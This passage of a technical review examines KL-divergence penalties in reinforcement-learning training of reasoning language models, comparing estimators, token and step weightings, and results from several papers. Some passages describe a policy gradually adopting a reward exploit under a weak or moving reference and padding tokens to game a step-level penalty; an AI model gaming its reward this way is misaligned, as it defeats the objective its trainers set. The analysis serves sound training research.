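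Rounding causes another problem. Large training systems use one program, the sampling engine, to generate outputs and another, the training engine, to compute gradients. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers differently and so assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The log-probabilities differ most for unlikely tokens. If rounding raises a token's score by 0.1 before the model converts scores into probabilities, the log-probability of a token with probability 0.99 changes by only 0.001, while that of a token with probability 0.01 changes by about 0.1. An update rule that promotes unlikely tokens therefore acts on the tokens for which the two engines' log-probabilities differ most.

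Tang and colleagues trained the 104-billion-parameter model with and without the KL penalty. Without it, the gap between the engines' log-probabilities kept growing, entropy collapsed and the reward eventually crashed. The penalty kept the gap under control, and the reward rose steadily. They conclude that the penalty is vital because it limits the policy's drift.

The growing gap also suggests a different remedy, correcting the mismatch directly. Tang and colleagues tested this by changing how the trainer computes the ratio $\rho$. The baseline took both of the ratio's probabilities from the sampling engine. Their correction took the numerator from the training engine, whose model the gradient changes, and kept the denominator as the probability the sampling engine gave the token when it wrote it. The ratio then accounts for both rounding and stale data.

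| Version | Outcome on the 104-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| Both probabilities from the sampling engine | Collapse within about 800 steps |
| The same, plus IcePop, which screens out tokens with extreme ratios | Collapse at about step 2,700 |
| Numerator from the training engine | Stable, with the gap near zero |

As in the run without a KL penalty, the baseline's gap exploded, its entropy fell to zero and its reward crashed. Tang and colleagues infer that the penalty and the correction work together and that training needs both. This inference depends on whether the correction was active in the penalty experiment and the penalty was active in the correction experiment, but they don't report either.

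If all other settings matched, the results fit only two setups. In the first, the penalty and the correction were both on by default, and each experiment removed one. Training then crashed whenever either was missing, so both are necessary. In the second, both were off by default, and each experiment added one. Either was then enough by itself, and a team with a good correction could drop the penalty. The first reading fits the paper's conclusion and is more natural for an ablation, which normally removes one part from a complete recipe. A run explicitly labelled as using the correction without the penalty would settle the question.

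The later stages of training provide a partial answer. After the first stage, Tang and colleagues sampled several solutions per problem from the trained model, kept the shortest correct one and had the model cut redundant passages. They then fine-tuned the original base model on these solutions, a step they call *self-distillation*. This shortened the traces and removed the numerical discrepancy that had built up between the engines.

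They then resumed reinforcement learning without a KL penalty but kept the ratio correction. Training remained stable, and the score rose from 88.1 to 92.5 per cent on AIME 2026 and from 71.2 to 78.1 per cent on the February 2026 round of HMMT, another mathematics competition. The correction was therefore enough to keep training stable without an anchor at this stage. It may not have been enough in the first stage, because two things had changed since then. The model started with a much smaller gap, and the trainer now averaged the loss over each output's tokens, which stopped outputs from growing without limit.

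Tang and colleagues' reason for dropping the penalty conflicts with NVIDIA's advice. *Scaling Up RL* accepts that a base model may do better without a penalty, but recommends keeping one when training starts from a model that already reasons well. Tang and colleagues kept the penalty for the base model and removed it once they had a model that reasoned well, because they thought it would then restrict exploration. The quality of the starting model does not seem to determine whether a penalty helps. Differences in the update rule, data reuse and the numerical gap fit the results better, and trainers can address each without a reference model.

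### Collapse in smaller experiments

*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2-VL, a model that accepts video, to answer questions such as how many chairs are in a room or which object is closest to a stool. It used GRPO with 14 outputs per question. Without a KL penalty (β = 0), training easily collapsed. Setting β to 0.0001 prevented this.

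The evidence for the collapse is a curve of the reward for using the required tags, which shows that the model stopped writing in the right form but not why. Liao and colleagues suggest that the nature of visual-spatial problems may be the cause. They did not test whether fresher data or a numerical correction would have worked as well. The result also has limited relevance to long reasoning traces, because their best 2-billion-parameter model was trained to give a short answer without any trace. It scored 35.4 on the benchmark, while the best version that wrote out its observations first scored 31.2.

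*Target Policy Optimization* found an even larger effect from removing GRPO's KL term, although the penalty there was a trust region, not an anchor. When a small model had to get a whole sequence of seven tokens right, GRPO's error was 14.5 per cent with β = 0.04 and 66.6 per cent with β = 0. For eight tokens, the errors were 27.6 and 92.5 per cent.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that this penalty mainly compensates for stale data. It varied how many times GRPO trained on each batch, with 32 outputs per prompt. When the trainer makes only one update per batch, the policy is still identical to the copy that generated the data, so the penalty has zero gradient. Assuming that each pass was a single update, GRPO effectively ran without a penalty in the one-pass condition, and its final error was 4.3 per cent. With four passes and an active penalty, it was 6.3 per cent. Fresh data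 without a penalty thus did about as well as stale data with one, but the pattern was erratic, with errors of 37.6 per cent for two passes per batch and 1.1 per cent for sixteen.

A trainer may still prefer to reuse each batch and limit the effects of staleness. *Target Policy Optimization* cites ScaleRL, a study of large-scale training that handles stale data without a second model, by capping the ratios used to reweight the data.

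### What a moving reference anchors

If the reference is updated during training, the penalty only keeps the policy close to a recent version of itself, so it limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it eventually moves from the initial model.

Suppose training has ten periods, the reference is reset after each, and the penalty keeps the policy within 0.1 nats of the current reference. (A real penalty sets no such hard limit.) The ten limits add up to 1 nat, but the policy can end up much further than that from its starting point.

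In the earlier example, the starting model produces an exploit once in a million outputs. Suppose training increases the exploit's probability as fast as the limit allows, without changing the relative probabilities of the other outputs.

| Periods completed | Probability of the exploit | Sum of the divergences so far, in nats | Divergence from the starting model, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0 | 0 |
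| 1 | 0.012 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.087 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 11.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.72 | 13.8 |

By the eighth period the policy uses the exploit every time. It has moved 13.8 nats from the starting model, although the divergences within the periods add up to only 0.72 nats. The last two periods change nothing, since the probability of using the exploit cannot rise further.

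The sums disagree because each divergence is an average over a different model's outputs. Write $\pi_0$ for the starting model and $\pi_k$ for the policy after period $k$. The log-ratios themselves do add up, so the total divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{10}\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_{k=1}^{10}\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_{10}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_k(o|x)}{\pi_{k-1}(o|x)}\right].$$

Every average here is over outputs of the final policy, $\pi_{10}$, whereas the divergence that the penalty measures in period $k$ averages the same log-ratio over outputs of $\pi_k$. In the first period, the exploit's log-ratio is about 9.4 nats, but it adds little to that period's divergence because only 1.2 per cent of outputs contain the exploit. The final policy always produces the exploit, so all 9.4 nats count towards the total. The sum of the per-period divergences can also overstate the total divergence. If the policy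 moves away in one period and returns in the next, both movements add to the sum, but the total divergence is zero.

At β = 0.0001, even a penalty against a fixed reference would reduce the exploit's reward of 1 by only about 0.0014. With a moving reference that stayed within 0.1 nats of the policy, the reduction would be at most 0.00001. The weak penalties in these recipes may steady training, but they cannot stop a policy from gradually adopting an exploit that raises its reward.

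The same applies to anything the starting model did well that the reward does not measure, such as recalling knowledge outside the training tasks or writing readable traces. A moving reference discourages sudden losses, but each reset removes the penalty for what the policy has already lost. During the last 400 steps of R1-Zero's run, the reference had already been through 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, so the penalty discouraged any return to the original model's habits.

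## The case for penalising some tokens or steps more than others

Every recipe so far sets one coefficient for the whole output. A digit copied from the line above counts as much as the word that opens a new approach, although the digit has only one sensible value and the word may decide whether the model reaches the answer. Several papers since 2025 argue that this equal treatment is the real fault, and that trainers should keep the penalty but spread it unevenly. If $D_t$ is the token-level KL at position $t$, their penalties all have the form

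$$\beta\sum_{t} w_t D_t,$$

sometimes divided by length. The ordinary penalty sets every weight $w_t$ to 1.

### Freeing the tokens where the model is unsure

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, studied a task small enough to show where the penalty hinders learning. They trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 to add numbers of up to $N$ digits, digit by digit in a fixed layout. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add numbers one or two digits longer, with a reward of 1 for a correct sum. Most of the layout carries over to longer numbers. The model errs mainly at a few tokens where it has to handle the extra digit and tends to treat the number as shorter than it is. Vassoyan and colleagues call these *critical tokens*. An error at one almost always makes the answer wrong, and the pre-trained model is much less certain there than elsewhere.

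Their weight relies on the uncertainty, which a trainer can compute at every token:

$$w_t=\left(\frac{H_{\max}-H_t}{H_{\max}}\right)^{\kappa}.$$

$H_t$ is the entropy of the pre-trained model's next-token distribution, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. $H_{\max}$ is the largest entropy the vocabulary allows, and the trainer chooses the exponent $\kappa$. With a vocabulary of 16 characters and $\kappa = 10$, a token gets a weight of 0.06 if the pre-trained model is split evenly between two options, and 0.82 if it gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The exponent would have to be larger for a modern language model, because with 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary, $H_{\max}$ is so large that an even split between two options still gets 0.55.

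The weighted penalty clearly beat the ordinary one for a model pre-trained on numbers of up to seven digits and then trained on eight. The probability of the right choice at the critical tokens rose and stayed high, whereas under the ordinary penalty it kept falling back towards its starting level. This is rare direct evidence of a KL penalty undoing a useful change, but it comes from a tiny model on a task with a rigid layout. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that the weight also fails when the pre-trained model is confidently wrong, because the penalty is then strongest where the policy most needs to change.

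The ordinary KL penalty already tends to be larger for departures where the reference is more certain, and weighting by certainty increases that difference. If the reference is split evenly between two tokens and the policy gives one of them a probability of 0.99, the divergence is 0.64 nats. If the reference gives one token 0.99 and the policy moves to an even split, the divergence is 1.6 nats.

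Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, apply a similar idea to models of up to 30 billion parameters. Their method, Archer, ranks the tokens of each output by entropy and sets

$$w_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } H_t \text{ is at or above the output's 80th percentile,}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with β = 0.001. In a 16,000-token trace, about 3,200 tokens would escape the penalty. The reasoning is that high-entropy tokens tend to be the words that steer an argument, while low-entropy tokens tend to complete facts or words that the model already knows. Archer computes the percentile within each output because outputs differ widely in average entropy. A threshold shared across a batch could leave only 4.34 per cent of a low-entropy output's tokens in the high-entropy group.

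Archer raised Qwen3-4B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks to 67.1, compared with 61.6 for GRPO without a KL term. Archer also loosens the clipping limit on high-entropy tokens from 0.2 to 0.5, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the KL penalty from that of the looser clipping. The scores of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, come closer to separating them.

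| Clipping limit on high-entropy tokens | No KL penalty | KL penalty on low-entropy tokens |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.2 | 26.0 | 27.7 |
| 0.5 | 26.6 | 29.4 |

The top-left score is for plain GRPO, which has a slightly looser upper clipping limit of 0.28. The penalty on low-entropy tokens added 1.7 points with narrow clipping and 2.8 with wide clipping, so it seems to do more than the clipping change alone. Without the penalty, entropy fell quickly and the outputs became repetitive. Raising β to 0.005 on the same tokens cut the score to 26.2.

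Liu, Wang and colleagues report that a uniform KL penalty slows learning and lowers the final score, but their table of KL weights varies only the weight on low-entropy tokens. It doesn't include a run with the penalty on every token, which would be needed to test the case for freeing uncertain tokens. Their scores are therefore better evidence for keeping the penalty on confident tokens than for lifting it from uncertain ones. Freeing the most uncertain fifth of tokens may also remove much of the total divergence from the penalty, in which case a smaller uniform β might work just as well.

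Archer also appears to compute entropy from the policy that generated the output, whereas Vassoyan and colleagues compute it from the frozen pre-trained model. If the policy learns to choose correctly at a token where the reference model has high entropy, the policy's own entropy there falls. Archer may then move the token into the penalised group and start pulling the policy back towards higher entropy. A penalty weight based on the frozen model would stay low.

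### Slowing the growth of certainty

Lin, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Policy Optimization*, apply the penalty to tokens that are becoming more certain. Their method, TEPO, uses the weight

$$w_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \hat A>0 \text{ and } \Delta H_t<0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\hat A$ is the output's advantage and $\Delta H_t$ is the change in the policy's entropy at that token. When an output scores above its group's average, training makes its tokens more likely. If they were already likely, entropy falls and the policy explores less. TEPO slows that fall without restraining the rest of the update.

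TEPO's $D_t$ measures distance from the copy of the policy that generated the data, so its penalty is a trust region rather than an anchor. The policy can therefore still become deterministic over many batches.

The tests on Qwen2.5-7B compare several choices of token, with scores averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Tokens under the KL penalty | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 32.21 |
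| All, at the best of five coefficients (0.001) | 31.81 |
| Falling entropy in above-average outputs (TEPO) | 32.59 |
| Rising entropy in below-average outputs | 31.47 |
| Both of these groups | 32.03 |

A uniform penalty was worse than none at every coefficient, and at β = 1 the model collapsed within 24 steps. Penalising the tokens TEPO selects worked best, but it beat training without a penalty by only 0.38 points, while two runs of plain GRPO with different random seeds differed by 0.55. Two TEPO runs scored 32.59 and 32.62, so the small gain may be real. Most of TEPO's advantage over GRPO comes from a separate change, which replaces each token's probability ratio with an average over the whole output and alone raised the score from 30.85 to 32.21. Lin and colleagues say they have not explained why penalising these particular tokens works.

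### Keeping the penalty on confident passages

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, use uneven penalties to shorten traces. For each token they take $\ell_t$, the log-probability that the model gave it, and compare it with the rest of the output:

$$z_t=\frac{\ell_t-\text{mean}(\ell)}{\text{std}(\ell)}.$$

They add up these scores over windows of ten tokens and mark the highest-scoring windows that do not overlap as *core*. All other tokens count as redundant. The rule, called *selective KL anchoring*, is

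$$w_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the token is redundant and the output exceeds its length budget,}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Besides the reward term, the objective subtracts $\gamma\log\pi_\theta(o_t|x,o_{<t})$ for each freed token, which pushes the token's probability down. The coefficient $\gamma$ grows with the share of the output that lies over budget. Selective KL anchoring thus frees tokens so that training can remove them, unlike Archer, which frees tokens so that the policy can explore with them.

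Across five models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, selective anchoring cut average output length by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2, while accuracy changed by −3.5 to +2.4 points. The test conditions favoured short outputs, because generation stopped at 8,192 tokens and the original 8-billion-parameter model averaged 7,737 tokens on AIME. For the smallest model, ordinary GRPO reached the same accuracy as selective anchoring, 42.3 per cent, but used 4,461 tokens instead of 2,023.

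Lifting the KL penalty may have contributed little to the reduction in length. Zeng and colleagues also tested a version that kept the penalty on every token and instead changed the advantages, adding a bonus for core tokens and a deduction for redundant tokens in overlong outputs. This version shortened the 8-billion-parameter model's outputs from 6,252 tokens to 2,313 and raised its accuracy from 61.9 to 68.3 per cent. Selective anchoring shortened outputs further, to 1,476 tokens, but reached only 62.7 per cent accuracy.

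Choosing which tokens to penalise by the probability the policy gave them also weakens the anchor on overlong outputs. Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the reference gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.226 nats, and the $k_3$ estimator averages to that value over both tokens. If the penalty applied only when the policy wrote the likelier token, the average would be 0.065, because the improbable token supplies most of the estimate. Real windows average over ten tokens, so the reduction would be less extreme.

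### Which tokens matter

The four rules rely on different signs of importance.

| Rule | Sign of importance | Tokens with a reduced penalty or none | Distance measured from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical-token weighting | Uncertainty of the pre-trained model | Uncertain tokens | Pre-trained model |
| Archer | Entropy rank within the output | The most uncertain fifth | Starting model |
| TEPO | Above-average reward and falling entropy | All tokens without both signs | Previous policy |
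| Selective KL anchoring | High probability compared with the rest of the output | Less probable passages of overlong outputs | Reference model |

In a correct but overlong output, the word "Wait" might begin a check that catches a mistake. If the pre-trained model gave checking and carrying on similar probabilities, and training is making the check more likely, the four methods treat the word differently. Critical-token weighting reduces the penalty on "Wait", and Archer removes it while the policy is still uncertain, so both let the policy learn the habit. TEPO slows the learning by penalising the change if the policy is becoming more certain. Selective KL anchoring opposes the habit if "Wait" falls in a low-scoring window, because it removes the penalty and then trains the model to write the word less often.

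Liu, Wang and colleagues treat low confidence as a sign that the model is making a choice, whereas Zeng and colleagues treat it as a sign of filler. Zeng and colleagues' own data support both views. They labelled 200 windows from 20 outputs by their main content. Of the core windows, 98 per cent were mainly symbols, such as fragments of equations, and only 1 per cent were mainly decisive reasoning. Of the lowest-scoring windows, 57 per cent were mainly hesitation or repetition, but 27 per cent were mainly decisive reasoning. The rule therefore keeps the KL penalty on symbols and removes it from hesitation, but also from much of the decisive reasoning.

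A word's importance also depends on where it appears. In one trace that Zeng and colleagues examined, an early "Wait" with a confidence score of +0.47 led the model to find that it had misread the problem. A later "Wait", with a score of −4.13, led it to recheck a step it had already confirmed, which added about 700 tokens. The useful check had the higher score in this trace, but they also report that useful self-corrections can have low scores. Some trust regions weight tokens by position, which avoids judging each token's importance, but researchers have to change tokens and see whether the answer changes to find out which ones matter.

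### Derivations and decisions

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, divide the trace by function. In their account, the model makes an attempt, consisting of some working and a candidate answer, and then decides whether to stop or try again. One network does both, but the probability of the whole trace is a product of attempt probabilities and decision probabilities. If there are $K$ attempts and attempt $k$ has $L_k$ tokens, the log-ratio behind the KL penalty is

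$$\underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token }j\text{ of attempt }k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{token }j\text{ of attempt }k)}}_{\text{attempts}}+\underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{decision }k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{decision }k)}}_{\text{decisions}},$$

where each probability depends on the text so far. Attempt $k$ contributes $L_k$ terms and the decision after it contributes one. If every term has a size of about $\delta$, the attempt costs $L_k\delta$ and the decision costs $\delta$. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the penalty holds derivations tightly and decisions loosely. The reward is balanced, because every token in an output gets the same advantage. Training should then improve the model's judgement about when to retry more than it improves the derivations.

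They tested this account on multiplication with two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating solutions that included retries. Both trained on four-digit by five-digit problems. On three-digit by nine-digit problems, the reinforcement-learning version scored 34 per cent and the imitation version scored 0 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues then estimated $p$, the probability that an attempt is correct, and $q$, the probability that the model retries after a wrong attempt. If the model always accepts a correct answer, its final accuracy is

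$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)q}.$$

With $p = 0.2$, a model that never retries scores 20 per cent, while a model that retries after half its errors scores 33 per cent, so the decision to retry clearly matters in this task. The reinforcement-learning version kept its retry rate $q$ at 40 to 60 per cent even on unfamiliar problems, while the imitation version's rate fell towards zero. However, the experiment compares reinforcement learning with imitation, not training with and without a KL penalty, so it does not show that the penalty's imbalance caused the difference.

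The theoretical claim also has a gap, because the number of terms doesn't determine their size. Much of a derivation is almost determined by the tokens before it. After "12 × 12 =", for example, both the policy and the reference will almost certainly write 144, so the divergence is close to zero. The policy can differ much more from the reference at a decision, such as whether to retry. If the reference retries 5 per cent of the time at some point and the policy retries 50 per cent of the time, that decision alone contributes 0.83 nats, compared with 0.3 nats for a 300-token derivation that averages 0.001 nats per token.

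The total can also mislead about how strongly the penalty constrains a decision. When the penalty is in the loss, as in GRPO, its effect on a decision token depends on the divergence at that token, and 300 derivation tokens beside it do not weaken that effect. When the penalty is in the reward, the case Zhao and colleagues analyse, a decision to retry also brings on the penalty for the next attempt. At 0.01 nats per token, another 300-token attempt adds 3 nats, so the decision to retry is heavily penalised even if its own term is small.

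### Giving each step equal weight

A trainer who still wanted to correct for length could use a *step-level anchor*. Divide the output into $M$ steps, where step $m$ has $n_m$ tokens, and average the penalty within each step before averaging across steps:

$$\frac{\beta}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{t\in\text{step }m}D_t.$$

Averaging within steps is essential because adding up the token penalties in each step, and then adding up the step totals, would give the ordinary summed penalty.

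The table below, which leaves out β, compares two cases of a 300-token derivation followed by a 3-token decision. In the first, every token diverges by 0.01 nats. In the second, the derivation tokens diverge by an average of 0.001 nats, the first decision token diverges by 0.83 nats, and the other two don't diverge.

| Case | Penalty | Derivation | Decision | Decision's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
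| Equal divergence | Sum over tokens | 3.00 | 0.03 | 1% |
| Equal divergence | Mean over tokens | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 1% |
| Equal divergence | Step-level anchor | 0.005 | 0.005 | 50% |
| Changed decision | Sum over tokens | 0.30 | 0.83 | 73% |
| Changed decision | Mean over tokens | 0.0010 | 0.0027 | 73% |
| Changed decision | Step-level anchor | 0.0005 | 0.138 | 99.6% |

Replacing the sum with a mean divides both parts by 303, so their ratio stays the same. The step-level anchor gives each decision token 100 times the weight of a derivation token. This evens out the penalty if the decision has barely changed, but if it has changed a lot, the decision accounts for nearly all of the penalty.

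Equal step weights may do the opposite of what a trainer wants. In Zhao and colleagues' account, reinforcement learning succeeds partly because the penalty leaves decisions free to improve. Equal step weights would constrain those decisions more, including many of the uncertain tokens that Archer frees. They would suit a trainer who is happy with the reference model's habits of checking and stopping and worries that training will erode them.

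Either use requires finding the steps, which is hard in free text. Zhao and colleagues locate decisions by phrases such as "Let me recompute" and "I made a mistake". As they discuss, models trained by imitation write these phrases fluently and then repeat the same answer, so the phrases are unreliable markers. A model can also decide to carry on without writing anything that marks the choice. Their working definition also counts all the text from such a phrase to the next candidate answer as part of the decision, so a decision can be as long as an attempt. This undermines the claim that a decision contributes about one term.

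Fixed windows can be set without interpreting the text, but their boundaries are arbitrary. Zeng and colleagues compared the core tokens selected with different window sizes. Of all the tokens selected with windows of ten or nine, 70 per cent were selected with both. For windows of ten and twenty, the figure was 43 per cent. The smallest model's accuracy stayed between 41.4 and 42.3 per cent with windows of 10 to 30 tokens, but fell to 38.4 per cent with windows of five. A step-level anchor would probably be more sensitive to boundaries, because the length of a step sets the weight of every token in it.

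The policy could exploit that dependence if the penalty were part of the reward. Padding the 3-token decision with 27 predictable tokens would cut its contribution in the second case from 0.138 to 0.014 without changing how often the model retries.

None of the experiments described here trains a model with a step-level penalty, so the case for using one rests on the counting argument. A fair test would compare step-level and token-level penalties on the same model, with each coefficient tuned separately. At the same β, the step-level penalty in the second case is about 37 times the token mean, so a difference in results might be due only to the stronger penalty.

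## The case for anchoring the whole episode

The weighted methods all penalise a token for the divergence at its own position and differ only in how heavily. But an early token also affects the text the policy is continuing thousands of tokens later, and the policy diverges from the reference much more after some texts than after others. An episode-level anchor penalises each token for this later divergence as well. The KL term in the original objective requires this because it compares distributions over complete outputs. However, Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that much of the code meant to minimise that term follows a different gradient.

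### The gradient of the episode-level penalty

Let $d_t$ be the log-ratio of the token at position $t$, which is the $k_1$ estimator. The episode-level KL is the average of $\sum_s d_s$ over the policy's outputs. An update changes this average in two ways, because it changes the log-ratios of any given output and also how often the policy writes that output:

$$\nabla\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla\sum_s d_s\Big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_s d_s\Big)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o|x)\Big].$$

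The first part is zero. The reference is fixed, so the gradient of the summed log-ratios is just $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o|x)$, which averages to zero because the probabilities of all outputs must sum to 1. In the second part, $\log\pi_\theta(o|x)$ is a sum over tokens. When the policy chooses the token at position $t$, the prefix has already fixed the earlier log-ratios, so they drop out by the same argument. This leaves

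$$\nabla\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\Big(d_t+\sum_{s>t}d_s\Big)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_t|x,o_{<t})\Big].$$

The $d_t$ term gives, on average, the gradient of the token-level KL at that prefix. The sum over later positions penalizes the token for the divergence that follows it. A token-level loss omits this sum because automatic differentiation treats the sampled prefixes as fixed data. The token-level terms still add up to the episode-level KL, but differentiating each one with its prefix held fixed does not give the gradient of the total.

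Suppose an output has two tokens, and the policy and the reference are both equally likely to start with *a* or *b*. After *a*, they agree. After *b*, the policy almost always writes a token that the reference writes only 0.67 per cent of the time, so the KL at the second token is about 5 nats. The episode-level KL is therefore about 2.5 nats. If the behaviour after each first token stayed the same, minimising the episode-level KL would cut the probability of *b* from 50 to 0.67 per cent. A token-level loss would leave it at 50 per cent, because the models already agree on the first token.

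The token-level loss pulls on the second token, and if that pull succeeds, the problem disappears. But if the reward depends on the second token, the policy may keep generating it, and the loss then does nothing to steer the policy away from *b*. How much this matters depends on β and on length. At β = 0.001, the penalty for 5 nats is only 0.005, so a slightly higher reward after *b* would outweigh it. At the same β, in a 16,000-token trace that diverges by 0.01 nats per token, the penalty on the first token is 0.16.

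### Which implementations are correct

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual ways of adding a KL penalty. The table gives the average gradient of each when the samples come from the current policy. The last row comes from Tang and Munos.

| Estimator | Place | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | Reward | Correct for the whole episode |
| $k_1$ | Loss | Zero |
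| $k_3$ | Reward | The correct gradient minus that of the token-level KL(reference ‖ policy) |
| $k_3$ | Loss | That of the token-level KL(reference ‖ policy), with prefixes fixed |
| $k_3$ | Reward and loss | Correct for the whole episode |
| Half the squared log-ratio of each token | Loss | Correct for the token-level KL(policy ‖ reference), with prefixes fixed |

Putting $k_1$ in the reward works because reinforcement learning already credits each token with the rewards that follow it. Differentiating $k_1$ as a loss fails because the reference's log-probability is a constant and disappears from the gradient. Each update then lowers the probability of every sampled token, however likely that token is under the reference. These changes cancel on average, so they only add noise.

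GRPO usually puts the $k_3$ estimator in the loss. This does restrain the policy, but Tang and Munos call the effect incidental. The restraint comes entirely from the $r-1$ term, which is included only to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any constant leaves the KL estimate correct on average but scales the penalty's gradient by that constant.

The gradient is also that of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(reference ‖ policy). Unlike the intended divergence, this one grows without limit as the policy stops producing something that the reference would produce. Suppose we treat each output as a single choice, the reference solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, a correct answer gets a reward of 1, and β is 0.04. The best policy is then wrong about once in 700 million attempts under the intended penalty, but about 4 per cent of the time under the reversed one.

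With $k_3$ in the reward, the two directions of the KL divergence oppose each other. When the policy is close to the reference, they nearly cancel, leaving almost no penalty. Further away, the reversed term pushes the policy to stop producing what the reference produces.

### What changes in training

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a competition mathematics dataset, and plotted reward against divergence from the reference. With $k_1$ in the loss, the policy moved furthest from the reference for a given reward, whatever the value of β. A correct gradient and $k_3$ in the loss gave similar curves. They attribute this similarity to the small divergence in these runs, since the two directions of KL are almost equal when the policy is close to the reference.

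The methods gave different results when the same model learned to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model by minimising the KL divergence between them, with no other reward. Using $k_3$ in the loss did little to reduce the divergence. A correct token-level gradient reduced it, and the full episode-level gradient reduced it faster. Tang and Munos report these results as curves, with almost no scores. The curves show that the full gradient is better at minimising KL when the models differ greatly, but not that it produces a model that reasons better.

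Shah and colleagues measured accuracy after training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, using only fresh samples, outputs of up to 1,024 tokens and β between 0.05 and 1. With $k_1$ in the loss, some runs on both models became unstable. With $k_3$ in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β. Training was stable with $k_3$ in the loss and with $k_1$ in the reward, and $k_1$ in the reward scored higher. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative gain was 6.2 per cent on mathematics and 19.1 per cent on college science questions, which were not part of the training. For Llama, the gains were 15.9 per cent on mathematics and 3.7 per cent on science.

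Shah and colleagues also put each estimator in both the reward and the loss, which gives a correct gradient with either estimator. At β = 0.1, both versions beat $k_3$ in the loss only, so the improvement doesn't depend on choosing $k_1$.

The result may depend on the strength of the penalty. The comparison holds β constant, but the same β does not restrain the policy equally under the two placements. Shah and colleagues also found that lower values of β gave better scores under both. Comparing the placements at equal divergence, as Tang and Munos did, would separate the effect of a better gradient from that of a looser penalty. The outputs were also short, so these experiments provide little evidence about traces of 16,000 tokens, where the omitted terms would be largest.

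### Stale data and the missing future term

The gradients in the table assume fresh samples, which GRPO has only for the first update on each batch. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, point out that GRPO corrects the reward term for stale data but not the KL term. Their remedy, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* also adopts, multiplies the estimator by the ratio of the token's current probability to its old one:

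$$\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t|x,o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_t|x,o_{<t})}\,k_3(o_t).$$

Besides accounting for stale data, this correction gives the gradient the intended direction, even on the first update, when the ratio is 1. The ratio contains the current policy, so it has a gradient of its own. When the trainer differentiates the product, the $r-1$ terms cancel, and the coefficient of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_t|x,o_{<t})$ becomes the ratio times $d_t$.

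The change is largest for tokens that the policy now rarely generates. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the reference gives it 0.5, ordinary $k_3$ in the loss pushes the token up with a coefficient of 499. The correction reduces the coefficient to 6.2 if the data was sampled from the current policy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes noisy updates and unstable training to the unbounded coefficients, but reports no run that isolates the correction.

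After 400 steps with Qwen3-4B, one version of Zhang and colleagues' method, RPG, scored 50.7 per cent on AIME 2025, against 44.7 for DAPO and 33.5 for GRPO. These results do not isolate the effect of anchoring the whole episode, because RPG also uses a different clipping rule and measures divergence from a recent copy of the policy.

The reweighted estimator remains a token-level loss, so it still ignores later divergence. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, add the missing terms. Their method, FRPO, computes GRPO's advantage from the verifiable reward alone and then subtracts the charge:

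$$\hat A_{i,t}^{\text{FRPO}}=\hat A_i-\beta\sum_{s\ge t}d_{i,s}.$$

The order matters because GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would also scale up a KL penalty inside the reward. The penalty would roughly double for a prompt the policy solves half the time and grow about tenfold for one it solves 1 per cent of the time, so it would depend on the prompt's difficulty. Yao and colleagues report that GRPO collapsed on all three of their models when they put the KL term in the reward. Shah and colleagues found the same placement stable, probably because they did not divide the advantages by the standard deviation in their MATH runs.

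Yao and colleagues trained on about 12,000 mathematics problems and measured *pass@16*, the percentage of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts.

| Base model | Benchmark | No KL | KL in the loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2025 | 16.8 | 18.3 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 29.4 | 46.5 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 34.2 | 50.9 | 42.2 |
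| Qwen3-30B-A3B | AIME 2024 | 53.1 | 51.3 | 63.9 |
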